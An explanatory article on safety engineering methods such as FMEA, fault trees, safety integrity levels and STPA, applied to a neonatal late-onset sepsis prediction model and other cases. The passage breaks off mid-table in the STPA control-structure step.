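# Safety engineering methods for preventing hazards in systems that contain AI

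## Hazards, losses and the steps of a safety process

Safety engineering is the discipline of preventing accidents by design. Safety engineers work out how an aircraft, a reactor, a railway signal or a hospital procedure could cause harm, then change it before the harm happens. They follow a fairly standard order of steps, but they disagree about why accidents happen and where to look for the causes. Adding AI models to these systems has intensified that disagreement.

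### Losses, hazards and risk

A loss is an outcome that a system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) includes death, injury, property damage, pollution, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information and harm to reputation. Stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent before any analysis begins.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) gives an example in which the loss is people dying of food poisoning and the hazard is the sale of food that contains pathogens. The hazard does not always lead to the loss, because a buyer may cook the food thoroughly. The distinction matters to engineers because they often control only the hazard. The designers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind direction during a release and may have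 no say over where the nearest city is, but they can do a great deal to prevent the plant from releasing radioactive material. A leaking brake line is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. An aircraft in flight could crash, but being in flight is not a hazard either, because the aircraft has to fly to serve its purpose.

A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to avoid a hazard. It is usually the hazard restated as something that must not happen. If the hazard is that a producer sells food containing pathogens, the constraint is that the producer must not sell such food. Some constraints apply after a hazard has arisen. For example, if two aircraft come too close to each other, someone or something must detect it and keep them from colliding.

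Risk combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. *System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military projects, grades severity in four categories and probability in six levels, and uses a table to combine them into a risk level. A mishap that could kill counts as catastrophic. If its probability is "remote", the risk is Serious; if it is "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, the risk is Medium. A deadly hazard is never rated Low, however rare it is, and is removed from the scale only when a designer eliminates it. Leveson, in *Safety-III*, calls the accuracy of such probabilities controversial for complex systems and defines safety without them, as freedom from the losses that stakeholders find unacceptable.

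### Why a reliable part can be unsafe

Safety and reliability are different properties, though people often treat them as the same. A part is reliable if it consistently does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental firm in coastal Washington State that installed an anti-theft device in its cars. The device disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' motion triggered the devices, and the ferry service stopped until the operator found enough tow trucks to clear the decks. Every device had worked as designed. A device with a dead battery would have let the customer drive off the ferry as usual, so a less reliable device would have been safer in this case.

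Only transport was lost in this case, but the same reasoning holds where lives are at stake. Leveson says that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. A more reliable anti-theft device would only have stranded more cars. Failures still matter, and slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, show unreliable and unsafe events as overlapping sets: some events are unreliable but harmless, some are unsafe without any failure, and some are both unreliable and unsafe.

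The problem came from the combination of the device, the ship's motion and the drivers' habit of switching off their engines, so an inspector examining the device on a workbench would have found nothing wrong with it. Engineers call such a combination of machines, software, people, organisations and rules that together produce an outcome a socio-technical system.

### A warning system for sepsis

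A hospital system that warns of late-onset sepsis is a good test case for these ideas because its small, simple AI component sits within a larger, more complex system. Late-onset sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that affects premature infants after their first few days. Its early symptoms are vague. The best available test is a blood culture, which can take up to 48 hours and can give false positives and false negatives, according to *Predicting late onset sepsis outcome in preterm infants*, a study at the Dutch university hospital UMC Utrecht. Doctors therefore often start antibiotics on suspicion. In 60% of cases, according to the Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), they gave precautionary treatment to infants whose blood tests then came back negative. Needless antibiotics harm the infants and encourage resistant bacteria.

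*Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction* (Van den Berg, Medina, Loohuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model built at UMC Utrecht to alert doctors earlier to late-onset sepsis in very premature infants. The researchers used the records of infants admitted to the hospital between 2008 and 2019, and matched 292 who had late-onset sepsis to 1,497 who did not. The model's inputs included heart rate and oxygen saturation, sampled every minute. The researchers excluded any variable that would have revealed that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

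The model is a logistic regression, according to its developers. (*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024), which uses the system as a case study, calls it a linear regression, but the developers' description is more reliable.) It multiplies each feature of the measurements by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum *z*, and converts the sum into an estimated probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) that an infant has sepsis. In the developers' simulation, the model updates this estimate every hour, and an alarm goes off when the estimate passes a threshold. The intended users are the clinicians who care for the infants. An alarm prompts them to begin diagnostic tests early, and they decide on the tests and the treatment.

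When doctors first suspected sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.73. This means that, given a random infant with sepsis and a random infant without it, the model would give the sick infant the higher estimate 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Van den Berg and colleagues then replayed whole hospital stays hour by hour, with a limit of three alarms a day to keep staff from ignoring the alarms. Within that limit, the model flagged at least 47% of sepsis cases before any doctor suspected them, leaving up to 53% without an earlier warning. Because these results come from old records and no clinician acted on the alarms, they don't show whether the alarms would have improved any infant's outcome.

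The AI model is only the formula and its weights. The AI system also includes the feed of patient data, the threshold and the screen that shows the alarm. Rismani and colleagues follow the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions; the model is one component of it. The socio-technical system also includes the nurses, the doctors, the laboratory and the ward's rules about who answers an alarm. A researcher can measure the model's AUC on a laptop, but whether an infant gets treatment in time also depends on the rest of the socio-technical system.

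### The safety process

The Department of Defense divides its safety process into eight elements, and Leveson lists a similar set of activities for industry in general. Apart from the paperwork, the two lists are in much the same order.

The process begins with drawing a boundary around the system, which Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to place around the parts over which the designers have some control. For the sepsis system, the boundary includes the data feed, the weights, the threshold, the display, staff training and ward rules, but not how prone the infants are to infection. If analysts drew the boundary around the model alone, their analysis would not cover alarms that nobody answers.

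The next step is to identify the losses and hazards. Rismani and colleagues name four losses for this system: death or injury of an infant, lost time, damage to the reputation of the physician in charge, and a breach of patient privacy. Two hazards are clear from the medicine: the ward may leave an infant with sepsis untreated, or it may give antibiotics to an infant who has no infection. A lower alarm threshold catches more sepsis but also produces more false alarms, so reducing the first hazard increases the second. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing at most seven or ten hazards. Each should describe the whole system, and none should contain the word "unsafe", because the analyst is defining what unsafe means at this step.

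Then the analyst looks for causes, a step called hazard analysis. Most of the field's methods and disagreements concern this step. Whatever the method, the analyst assumes bad conditions. For example, brakes that are good enough at ordinary speeds may not stop a car in time at 100 miles an hour on a wet road.

Once the designers know the causes, they remove or reduce the hazard and then check their work. The Department of Defense asks the team to check that the measure is in place and that it works. For the sepsis alarm, the first check mostly means inspecting software, while the second needs evidence from a ward. NL AIC, writing about an earlier Utrecht model, cites European medical-device rules as a reason for thorough evaluation before clinical use. In defence projects, a designated authority must also formally accept any remaining risk before the project exposes anyone to it.

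Once the system is in use, operators keep checking whether the assumptions behind the analysis still hold, because staff, equipment and patients change. Leveson argues that a long run without accidents makes people overconfident, while the risk stays the same or rises as they become less careful. When an incident does happen, investigators use it to find the assumption that was wrong. For instance, if staff keep making mistakes in the same procedure, its designers misjudged how people behave. Engineers then return to the earlier steps with what the investigators learned.

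### Which remedy to try first

Engineers do not treat all remedies as equal. The Department of Defense ranks them from the most effective to the least:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a different design or material.
2. Alter the design so that a mishap becomes less likely or less severe.
3. Add engineered features or devices, such as an automatic cut-off, that interrupt a mishap or reduce its risk.
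4. Add warning devices that alert people to the danger.
5. Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment.

Leveson illustrates the reasoning with hospital tubing. Separate tubes carry medication, oxygen and nutrition to a patient, and staff sometimes connect the wrong ones. If each kind of tube has a differently shaped connector, nobody can make that mistake. Policies and checks make it rarer but still possible. Noticing and undoing a wrong connection before it does serious harm is less desirable than preventing it, but Leveson would have a hospital provide for both. The usual objection to differently shaped connectors is that universal ones are cheaper and more convenient.

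Warnings and training rank low because they work only if people follow them. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide to the defence ranking, lists human error as a weakness of both, and staff turnover as a weakness of procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against relying on the lowest group alone where a mishap could kill or cause severe injury. It also does not let anyone record a hazard as eliminated because of warnings or training, however extensive.

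By this ranking, the sepsis alarm is a fourth-rank remedy, because it only alerts a person, who must then do the right thing. It also creates hazards, including false reassurance and needless antibiotics. To address these, a safety engineer would first look for a change to the design, such as a display that goes blank when sensor data stop arriving, before turning to training for doctors, which is easier but ranks lowest.

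### Two meanings of "process model"

The term "process model" causes needless confusion in this literature. In project management, it means a sequence of engineering activities. The U.S. Coast Guard, for example, used it for its scheme for bringing human factors into the purchase of new ships and equipment. The steps from boundary to incident review are a process model in this sense, but "safety process" is a plainer name for them.

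Leveson and Thomas instead use it to mean the picture that a controller, whether a person or a program, has of the thing it controls. "Controller's model" is a less ambiguous term for this. A driver who believes that the car is in Park when it is in Reverse may act dangerously even though the car is working properly. A doctor on the neonatal ward has such a model of each infant, drawn from the monitors, bedside observation and the alarm. If the doctor takes a silent alarm as a sign of health, that model may be wrong even when every machine on the ward is working properly.

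### Four views of how accidents happen

The oldest of the four main views is that accidents come from failures of parts or people, so engineers should list the possible failures and trace what follows from each, as they do in failure tables and fault trees. Leveson holds that accidents happen when safety constraints are not adequately enforced, whether or not a part has failed. Her theory STAMP and the analysis method STPA are based on this view. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who often disagrees with her, holds that accidents come from normal work, in which people constantly adjust what they do and the adjustments occasionally combine badly. The fourth view is that whoever builds or runs a system must show, with a structured argument and evidence, that it is safe enough for a stated use.

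Their adherents disagree about whether an analysis of control finds hazards that an analysis of failures misses, and about whether anyone can honestly state the risk as a number. AI adds further questions. The Utrecht model got its weights from data, so no engineer wrote down what it should do for each infant, and it is unclear what would count as a failure of such a part. A general-purpose model has no definite use to analyse, because people can put it to tasks its developer never foresaw. And when the developer, hospital and regulator each control a piece of the system, someone has to decide which of them must enforce the constraints.

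## The view that accidents come from failures

In the oldest of the four views, an accident is the end of a chain of events that began with a failure. For example, a seal leaks, a wire breaks or a nurse misreads a label, and each event causes the next until there is a loss, unless something interrupts the chain. Engineers who take this view list the possible failures, rank them by importance and add protection against the worst. The protection may make a failure less likely or stop the chain further along, as a spare pump does when the main one breaks down.

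The two main tools, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the fault tree, came from American weapons programmes. Barsalou, in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022), traces FMEA to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

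These tools suited the hardware of the time. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues against using them on AI but explains that they work on hardware because engineers know what each part is for, how long it runs on average before it fails, how long a repair takes, and how it can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak, and operating experience and the manufacturer's instructions cover most of the possibilities. With a short list of failures and a measured rate for each, an engineer can calculate how much a spare part improves safety.

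### FMEA step by step

An FMEA is a table that a team fills in from the bottom of the system upwards. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German car industry's quality body, divides the work into seven steps, from planning to documentation. The team sets the limits of the analysis, diagrams the system's parts or process steps, and writes down what each one is supposed to do, then how it could fail to do it.

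Each answer is a failure mode, such as a headlight switch that sticks in the "on" position in cold weather. The team then links each failure mode to its cause and its effect. Whether something counts as a cause or a failure mode depends on which part the team is analysing. A cracked joint inside the switch is a cause when the team analyses the switch, but a failure mode when it analyses the joint.

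Next come the scores, usually from 1 to 10. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophe, and occurrence from very rare to almost inevitable. Detection measures how likely the failure is to slip through, so a high score is bad. On the scales that Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, take from radiotherapy, an occurrence of 1 means that a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time and a 10 means more than 5%. A detection score of 10 means that staff catch the failure in at most 20% of cases. The team multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number (RPN):

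RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. The team starts with the rows that have the highest RPNs, chooses a remedy for each, and scores the row again with the remedy in place.

The direction of the detection scale is easy to reverse. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which introduces FMEA to machine-learning practitioners, and *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) both print it running from least to most likely to be detected. A team that followed either version exactly would give priority to failures that are easy to detect.

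Two rows for the sepsis system might look like this. All the scores are illustrative.

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient data feed | Heart-rate readings freeze | A sensor works loose | The model keeps scoring old readings, and a sick infant sets off no alarm | 10 | 3 | 8 | 240 |
| Model and threshold | Alarm for an infant with no infection | Harmless changes that resemble sepsis | Needless tests and antibiotics | 4 | 9 | 7 | 252 |

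The frozen feed gets an 8 for detection because a frozen estimate looks much like a steady one. If the display went blank whenever readings stopped arriving, that score might fall to 2 and the RPN to 60. The false alarm gets a 7 because blood cultures are slow to show that an infant was never infected.

Real tables are much longer. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of FMEA in children's hospital care, includes a study of how a neonatal intensive care unit handled medication. The study team found 72 failure modes, 30 of which exceeded its cut-off for high risk. One of the highest-scoring, at 273, was "lack of medication safety training", though a stricter team would probably have listed it as a cause.

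### The objection to multiplying the scores

In the sepsis table, the false alarm outranks the frozen feed, although the frozen feed is more likely to kill a patient. In *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005), Bowles blamed this kind of result on multiplying the scores. The scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and a product of ranks has no clear meaning. If the team had given the false alarm a severity of 3 instead of 4, its RPN would have dropped to 189 and the order would have reversed.

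Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out the arithmetic that follows from Bowles's argument. Multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 can give only 120 different products, so 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 never occur. A risk priority number (RPN) of 120 can come from 24 different combinations of scores, some of which describe very different dangers. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, occurrence and detection give 192, and so do scores of 8, 3 and 8. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second, so an extra point of severity counts for more when the harm is mild.

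The car industry has largely accepted this criticism. Its older rules already worked around the problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020). In 2019 the American industry body, AIAG, and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority (AIAG, 2019). Teams still give three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and that rates the priority as high, medium or low.

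Barsalou gives two failures that both have an RPN of 120. One has severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, and is high priority. The other has severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, and is low priority. The frozen sepsis feed would also have high priority. A team must act on a high-priority failure or write down why existing measures are enough.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of scores to check whether the new method creates more work. Acting on every high and medium rating took as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more, and acting on only the high ratings took fewer. Other engineers had proposed alternatives to multiplying the scores much earlier. In *A new approach for evaluation of risk priorities of failure modes*, Franceschini and Galetto (2001) ranked failures without converting the team's verbal judgements into numbers. Many teams outside the car industry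 still multiply the scores.

Shebl and colleagues also found reason to doubt the scores themselves, which a better table cannot correct. Two teams at English teaching hospitals each carried out an FMEA on the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years, but their scores for severity and probability did not correlate significantly with those in the incident database.

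The mismatch in scores is weak evidence, because staff don't report every incident and they grade the harm that happened, not the harm that could have happened. The incidents that the teams had not foreseen are stronger evidence. Seven of the nine were omitted doses.

### HAZOP

A more systematic set of questions might have caught the omitted doses. HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry, uses guide words to prompt such questions. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) lists "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Pepperl+Fuchs, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, adds "early", "late", "before" and "after".

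A team divides the system into sections and pairs each guide word with properties of each section, such as flow or pressure. For example, "no" and "flow" make "no flow". For each pair that makes sense, the team works out what could cause it, what would result, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. For the sepsis alarm, "late" means the alarm sounds after the infant is visibly ill, and "other than" means the alarm is for the wrong infant. The work usually takes several weeks.

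Analysts using HAZOP look for departures from what the designers intended, so they don't need to start from a broken part. That makes the method easier to adapt to software. Korean engineers used a version of it on the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with longer prompts in place of the guide words. For one prompt, they checked what would happen if a sensor value fell below its possible range. The program handled such a value correctly, but only after running all its other logic. The team judged that safe but clumsy and recommended checking for it first.

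### Fault trees

FMEA considers each failure separately, so it can miss accidents that need several things to go wrong together. Barsalou counts this as a weakness, as do Sulaman and colleagues. With a fault tree, the analyst works in the other direction, starting with one unwanted outcome and asking what could cause it.

That outcome is the top event. Before drawing the tree, the analyst decides what to leave out and how finely to divide the parts. Teikari warns that a bad decision here can hide a danger, such as when an analyst assumes that a nuclear plant will always have outside power. The analyst then connects the top event to its immediate causes through gates. An AND gate means all the causes must happen, and an OR gate means any one is enough. The analyst breaks each cause down in the same way until only basic events remain, such as the failure of a single component.

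In Teikari's example, a tank needs water for four hours and either of two pumps, A and B, can supply it. The top event, too little water, requires both pumps to fail. Each pump has four possible faults, any of which stops it. With × for AND and + for OR, the tree becomes

top event = (A1 + A2 + A3 + A4) × (B1 + B2 + B3 + B4)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs, such as A1 with B3. Each pair is a minimal cut set, meaning a group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event but would not be if any event were removed. Analysts look for small cut sets because a set with one member is a single fault that can cause the top event by itself.

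If the analyst has failure rates for the parts, the tree also gives a probability. The probability that several independent events all happen is the product of their probabilities. If each pump fault has a probability of 0.01, each pair has a probability of 0.0001, and the 16 pairs add up to 0.0016. The exact figure is 0.00155, because the sum counts some overlaps more than once. (Teikari prints 0.148, apparently by using 0.01 as the probability of a whole pair.) A single pump would fail with a probability of 0.039, so the spare makes a water shortage about 25 times less likely.

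A tree for the sepsis system can be even simpler. The top event is that an infant with sepsis goes untreated. For this to happen, the model must miss the case AND the clinician must fail to notice it. Suppose, as illustrative figures, that the model misses 0.2 of cases and the clinician fails to notice 0.3 of them. If the two are independent, the probability that a sick infant goes untreated is

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

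Without the model it would be 0.3, so the alarm appears to have removed four-fifths of the danger.

### When two protections fail together

The 0.3 describes a clinician who watches every infant closely. Once the alarm has worked well for a year, staff may come to rely on it and look less carefully at infants for whom it stays silent. The tree needs the probability that the clinician fails to notice *given that the model has already missed the case*. If that has risen to 0.8, the result is

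0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

This is nearly three times the first answer, although the model is as accurate as before, so a test of the model alone would not reveal the change. The ward is still safer than it was without the alarm, but the alarm now removes less than half of the danger.

Engineers worry about a related problem called common-cause failure, in which one event disables several protections that the analysis counted as separate. Suppose that the model and the bedside monitor share a sensor, and that the clinician goes by the monitor. A loose sensor, F, then appears in both branches of the tree. Let T be a sick infant whose estimate stays below the threshold, and S a clinician who misreads the vague early signs. The tree becomes

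(F + T) × (F + S) = F + (T × S)

The loose sensor is now a cut set by itself. If it accounts for 0.05 of both the 0.2 and the 0.3, the probability that an infant goes untreated rises from 0.06 to about 0.09, even though no part has become less reliable. These figures are again illustrative.

With staff reliance, the first protection weakens the second rather than sharing a fault with it. In both cases, the calculation at the AND gate underestimates the chance that both protections fail. The two protections in the sepsis tree were probably never independent, even without a loose sensor or an over-trusting doctor, because the model and the doctor both use heart rate and oxygen levels. Sepsis is hard for either to catch in an infant whose readings barely change. A hospital could recover some independence by having a nurse assess each infant before looking at the model's estimate.

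### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable a protection must be. A level applies to a safety function, which is one complete protective task, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high.

If the function has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, the level limits its dangerous failures per hour. The table combines figures from the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *ISO 61508 Development* (2024) and Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*.

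| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces risk | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The required level depends on the gap between the risk without the protection and the risk that people will tolerate. Suppose a pressure vessel would burst once in 10 years without protection, and its owners will accept one burst in 5,000 years. The safety function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail on at most 1 demand in 500, which corresponds to SIL 2. According to the Edinburgh slides, the analyst should consider common causes here too, including any that could both create the emergency and disable the protection,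 such as a fire that overheats the vessel and burns through the valve's cable.

With the illustrative miss rate of 0.2, the sepsis model fails twice as often per demand as SIL 1, the lowest level, allows. The per-hour column applies here because a ward sees more than one case a year. The Utrecht records averaged about 24 sepsis cases a year. Missing a fifth of them would mean about five misses a year, or 0.0006 an hour, which is more than 50 times the SIL 1 limit. An engineer following the standard could not count the model as a safety function, though it might still be a useful aid to doctors.

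Software needs a different approach because it does not wear out. The same input in the same state normally gives the same result, so a software failure comes from a design mistake that was there from the start. Testing cannot establish the rates in the table. At the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, an engineer would expect to run the program for about 11,000 years to observe one failure.

For software, a level therefore sets how rigorously the developers must work. *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, a guide from the automation company Omron, explains that software has no level in isolation. "SIL 3 software" is shorthand for software built with methods strict enough for a particular SIL 3 function. The standard lists techniques for each stage, including requirements, architecture, detailed design, testing and integration, and the demands become stricter as the level rises.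 Engineers accept the use of these techniques as evidence of care, in place of a failure rate that nobody can measure.

IEC is revising the standard to cover AI in more detail. The draft that the British Standards Institution published for comment, *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, sorts AI software into three classes. Class I is software that developers can build and check under existing safety standards, and the draft covers it directly. The draft covers class II only in combination with additional requirements from another document. For class III, where nobody has yet identified adequate methods, the draft allows a safety integrity level only for the hardware that runs the software. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. In *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association says it expects publication in early 2027.

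### FMEA applied to machine learning

Khlaaf's objection to using FMEA on AI extends the point about software. FMEA looks for defects in components and assumes that components fail at random, while a trained model's harmful behaviour comes from its design and its interaction with everything around it. Khlaaf would still use FMEA to find component defects, but as part of a broader analysis of the whole system.

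People who have adapted the method mostly respond by including more in the table. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) examined systems that generate images from text. The study included interviews with experts, workshops with artists, and a separate FMEA at each of three scopes along the development process. It warns that the choice of scope can change the results drastically.

Radiotherapy has gone furthest in practice. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that outlines organs and plans treatment, describes an FMEA in which Kisling and colleagues scored the risks of one such tool, first with the usual manual checks and then with automated checks built in. Both the highest and the average risk score fell with the automated checks. This is encouraging, but the scores are judgements, not counts of harm, and averaging them repeats the arithmetic that Bowles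 criticised.

Mercolli and colleagues published a fully worked table for a generic hospital process in which a model finds tumours on a scan, a physician interprets the output, and the patient is treated based on the physician's decision. They counted the model as one step in the process and scored three ways it could give a wrong result. A hardware fault got an RPN of 5 and unsuitable input got 30. Lack of robustness, meaning that small changes in the input can cause wrong results, got 240, twice the next-highest score in the table.

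That score of 240 largely reflects a lack of information. The researchers knew nothing about the model's robustness, so they assumed the worst and gave it a 10 for detection. They want vendors to share their own risk assessments so that hospitals don't have to assume the worst. Their remedies mostly concern people: better training, more time to read scans, and a second person to sign off on decisions.

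A less prominent row, the one for a physician who misreads a case because the model's output was wrong, may matter more. Its scores are 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and only 2 for detection, which assumes that someone will nearly always catch the mistake. The same assumption failed in the sepsis tree when staff began to rely on the alarm. If physicians came to trust the model in the same way and the detection score rose to 8, the RPN would rise from 120 to 480, the highest in the table.

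## The view that accidents come from inadequate control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built her theory of safety around accidents in which no part of the system breaks down. Such an accident can happen when a physician comes to trust a model too much. She argues that a system with a lot of software can cause a loss even when every part meets its specification.

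Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, explains that software causes harm by doing what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. She traces most software-related losses to flawed requirements, which arise when developers misunderstand how the surrounding system works or do not plan for a state it could enter. Operators used to run machinery by following set procedures, but now they mostly supervise automation, so their mistakes often come from confusion about what the system is doing.

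### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in December 1999 as it descended to Mars. The atmosphere, a parachute and then descent engines were supposed to slow it. The software had to shut the engines down as soon as the lander touched down, to avoid damaging the craft, and relied on very sensitive sensors in the legs to detect the landing.

The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded during the descent. According to Leveson and Thomas (2018), this was expected, but nobody put it in the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. The software engineers had decided to start it early to even out the processor's load. The program treated a false signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. CBS News reported that the craft would have hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour.

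Nobody can be certain that this caused the crash, because the lander sent back no data during its descent. Young, in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, called it the most probable cause, based on extensive tests. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, also considered other explanations plausible, including a loss of control and ground too rough for the design, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. Leveson's argument holds whatever the actual cause, because it requires only that the design could crash in this way with every part working.

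In this account, the legs unfolded correctly, the sensors responded to movement, and the software cut the engines when it received the signal. A defender of the older view could count the defective requirements as a failure. Leveson would agree that they were defective, but she argues that engineers who examine how each part, taken one at a time, could depart from its specification have no reason to find the problem. An FMEA team might well have written "engines stop too early" in its table, but to fill in the cause, someone had to connect a fact about the legs with a decision about processor load.

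### STAMP

Engineers have long dealt with complicated things by taking them apart. They can find a machine's weight, for example, by weighing each piece and adding up the results. FMEA and fault trees treat safety in much the same way. Leveson and Thomas list the assumptions behind this approach: the parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as they do together, there must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and analysts must be able to study the interactions two at a time. The simple fault tree for the sepsis ward gave the wrong answer because the clinician behaves differently as part of the whole system, watching infants less closely once an alarm is in place.

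Leveson set out an alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). In this theory, safety emerges from the way parts interact, and losses occur when nothing adequately enforces the safety constraints on the system's behaviour. A broken part can cause this, but so can a flawed requirement, a misleading display or a manager's decision to cut training.

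Constraints need someone or something to enforce them, and in most systems the enforcers form a hierarchy. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm. Air traffic controllers therefore direct flight crews, crews direct the aircraft's automation, and the automation directs physical equipment such as the brakes. Each level limits the behavior of the level below and receives feedback about that behavior.

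Each link in the hierarchy is a control loop. The table shows the parts of two of these loops, one in which software controls the lander's descent and one in which a clinician controls an infant's treatment.

| Part of the loop | Mars Polar Lander | Neonatal ward |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Landing software | Clinician |
| Control algorithm: how the controller chooses what to do | Shut down the engines on landing | Medical training and ward rules |
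| Controller's model: its picture of the thing it controls | A stored value for whether the craft has landed | The clinician's belief about the infant's condition |
| Actuator: what carries out the command | Engine controls | The nurse who gives the drug |
| Controlled process | The descent | The infant's illness |
| Sensor | Leg sensors | Bedside monitor, blood culture |
| Feedback | Landing signal | Heart rate, test result |

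The lander's control algorithm was right to stop the engines on landing, but its model recorded a landing that had not happened. Central to Leveson's theory is the idea that a controller, whether a program or a person, can follow its rules perfectly and still give a dangerous command because its model is wrong.

Delayed feedback can also make a controller's picture of the system wrong. For example, a doctor who waits for the result of a slow blood culture may treat a sick infant too late. In control terms, the culture is a slow sensor, and precautionary antibiotics are a response to its delay, though a doctor who gives them is acting without that feedback. An earlier warning would help by giving the doctor another source of feedback.

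Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability of failure. This makes risk harder to measure, because an engineer can compare a failure rate with a target, but there is no agreed unit for the strength of a hospital's controls.

### STPA step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. They can start the analysis before they have a detailed design, whereas the older methods generally need a fairly complete diagram of the system.

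Rismani and colleagues used STPA to analyse the Utrecht sepsis model while it was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that clinicians did not use. For the clinical stage, they analysed the alarm system, the physician, the laboratory and the infant, and left out nurses and parents for simplicity. A hospital that planned to switch the alerts on would also need to analyse its own managers and the developers. The wider analysis that follows is illustrative, but it builds on the work of Rismani and colleagues.

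The analyst begins with the losses, links each hazard to the losses it could cause, and restates each hazard as a constraint. Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" ("to be determined") wherever experts will have to supply a number later.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: An infant with sepsis goes untreated for more than TBD hours | Death or injury; the physician's reputation | The ward must start treatment within TBD hours of the onset of sepsis |
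| H-2: An infant with no infection receives antibiotics | Injury; lost time; the physician's reputation | The ward must not give antibiotics to an infant with no infection. If it does, it must find out and stop them within TBD hours |
| H-3: An infant's records reach someone with no right to see them | Patient privacy | Only authorised people may see the records |

The constraint for H-2 has a second part because no ward can fully meet the first part. Until the test result arrives, doctors will sometimes treat infants who turn out to be healthy, so the design also has to limit the harm from that treatment.

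Rismani and colleagues list a physician's misunderstanding of the model's output as a hazard. Under Leveson and Thomas's rules, the misunderstanding is a possible cause of a hazard, because it is one person's belief rather than a state of the whole system. An analyst who starts with the misunderstanding may overlook other causes of late treatment, such as an alert that never reaches the physician.

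### STPA step 2: the control structure

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A table can hold the same information as the diagram.

| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | Developers | Performance requirements; permission to switch on the alerts | Test results before launch |
| Hospital management | Clinicians | Staffing, training, rules for answering alerts | Incident reports, antibiotic use |
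| Developers | Alert system | Weights, threshold, software updates | None after launch |
| Alert system | Clinician | Raise alert | Acknowledgement of the alert |
| Clinician | Laboratory | Order blood culture | Test result |
| Clinician | Infant's treatment | Start or stop antibiotics | Monitor readings, examination |

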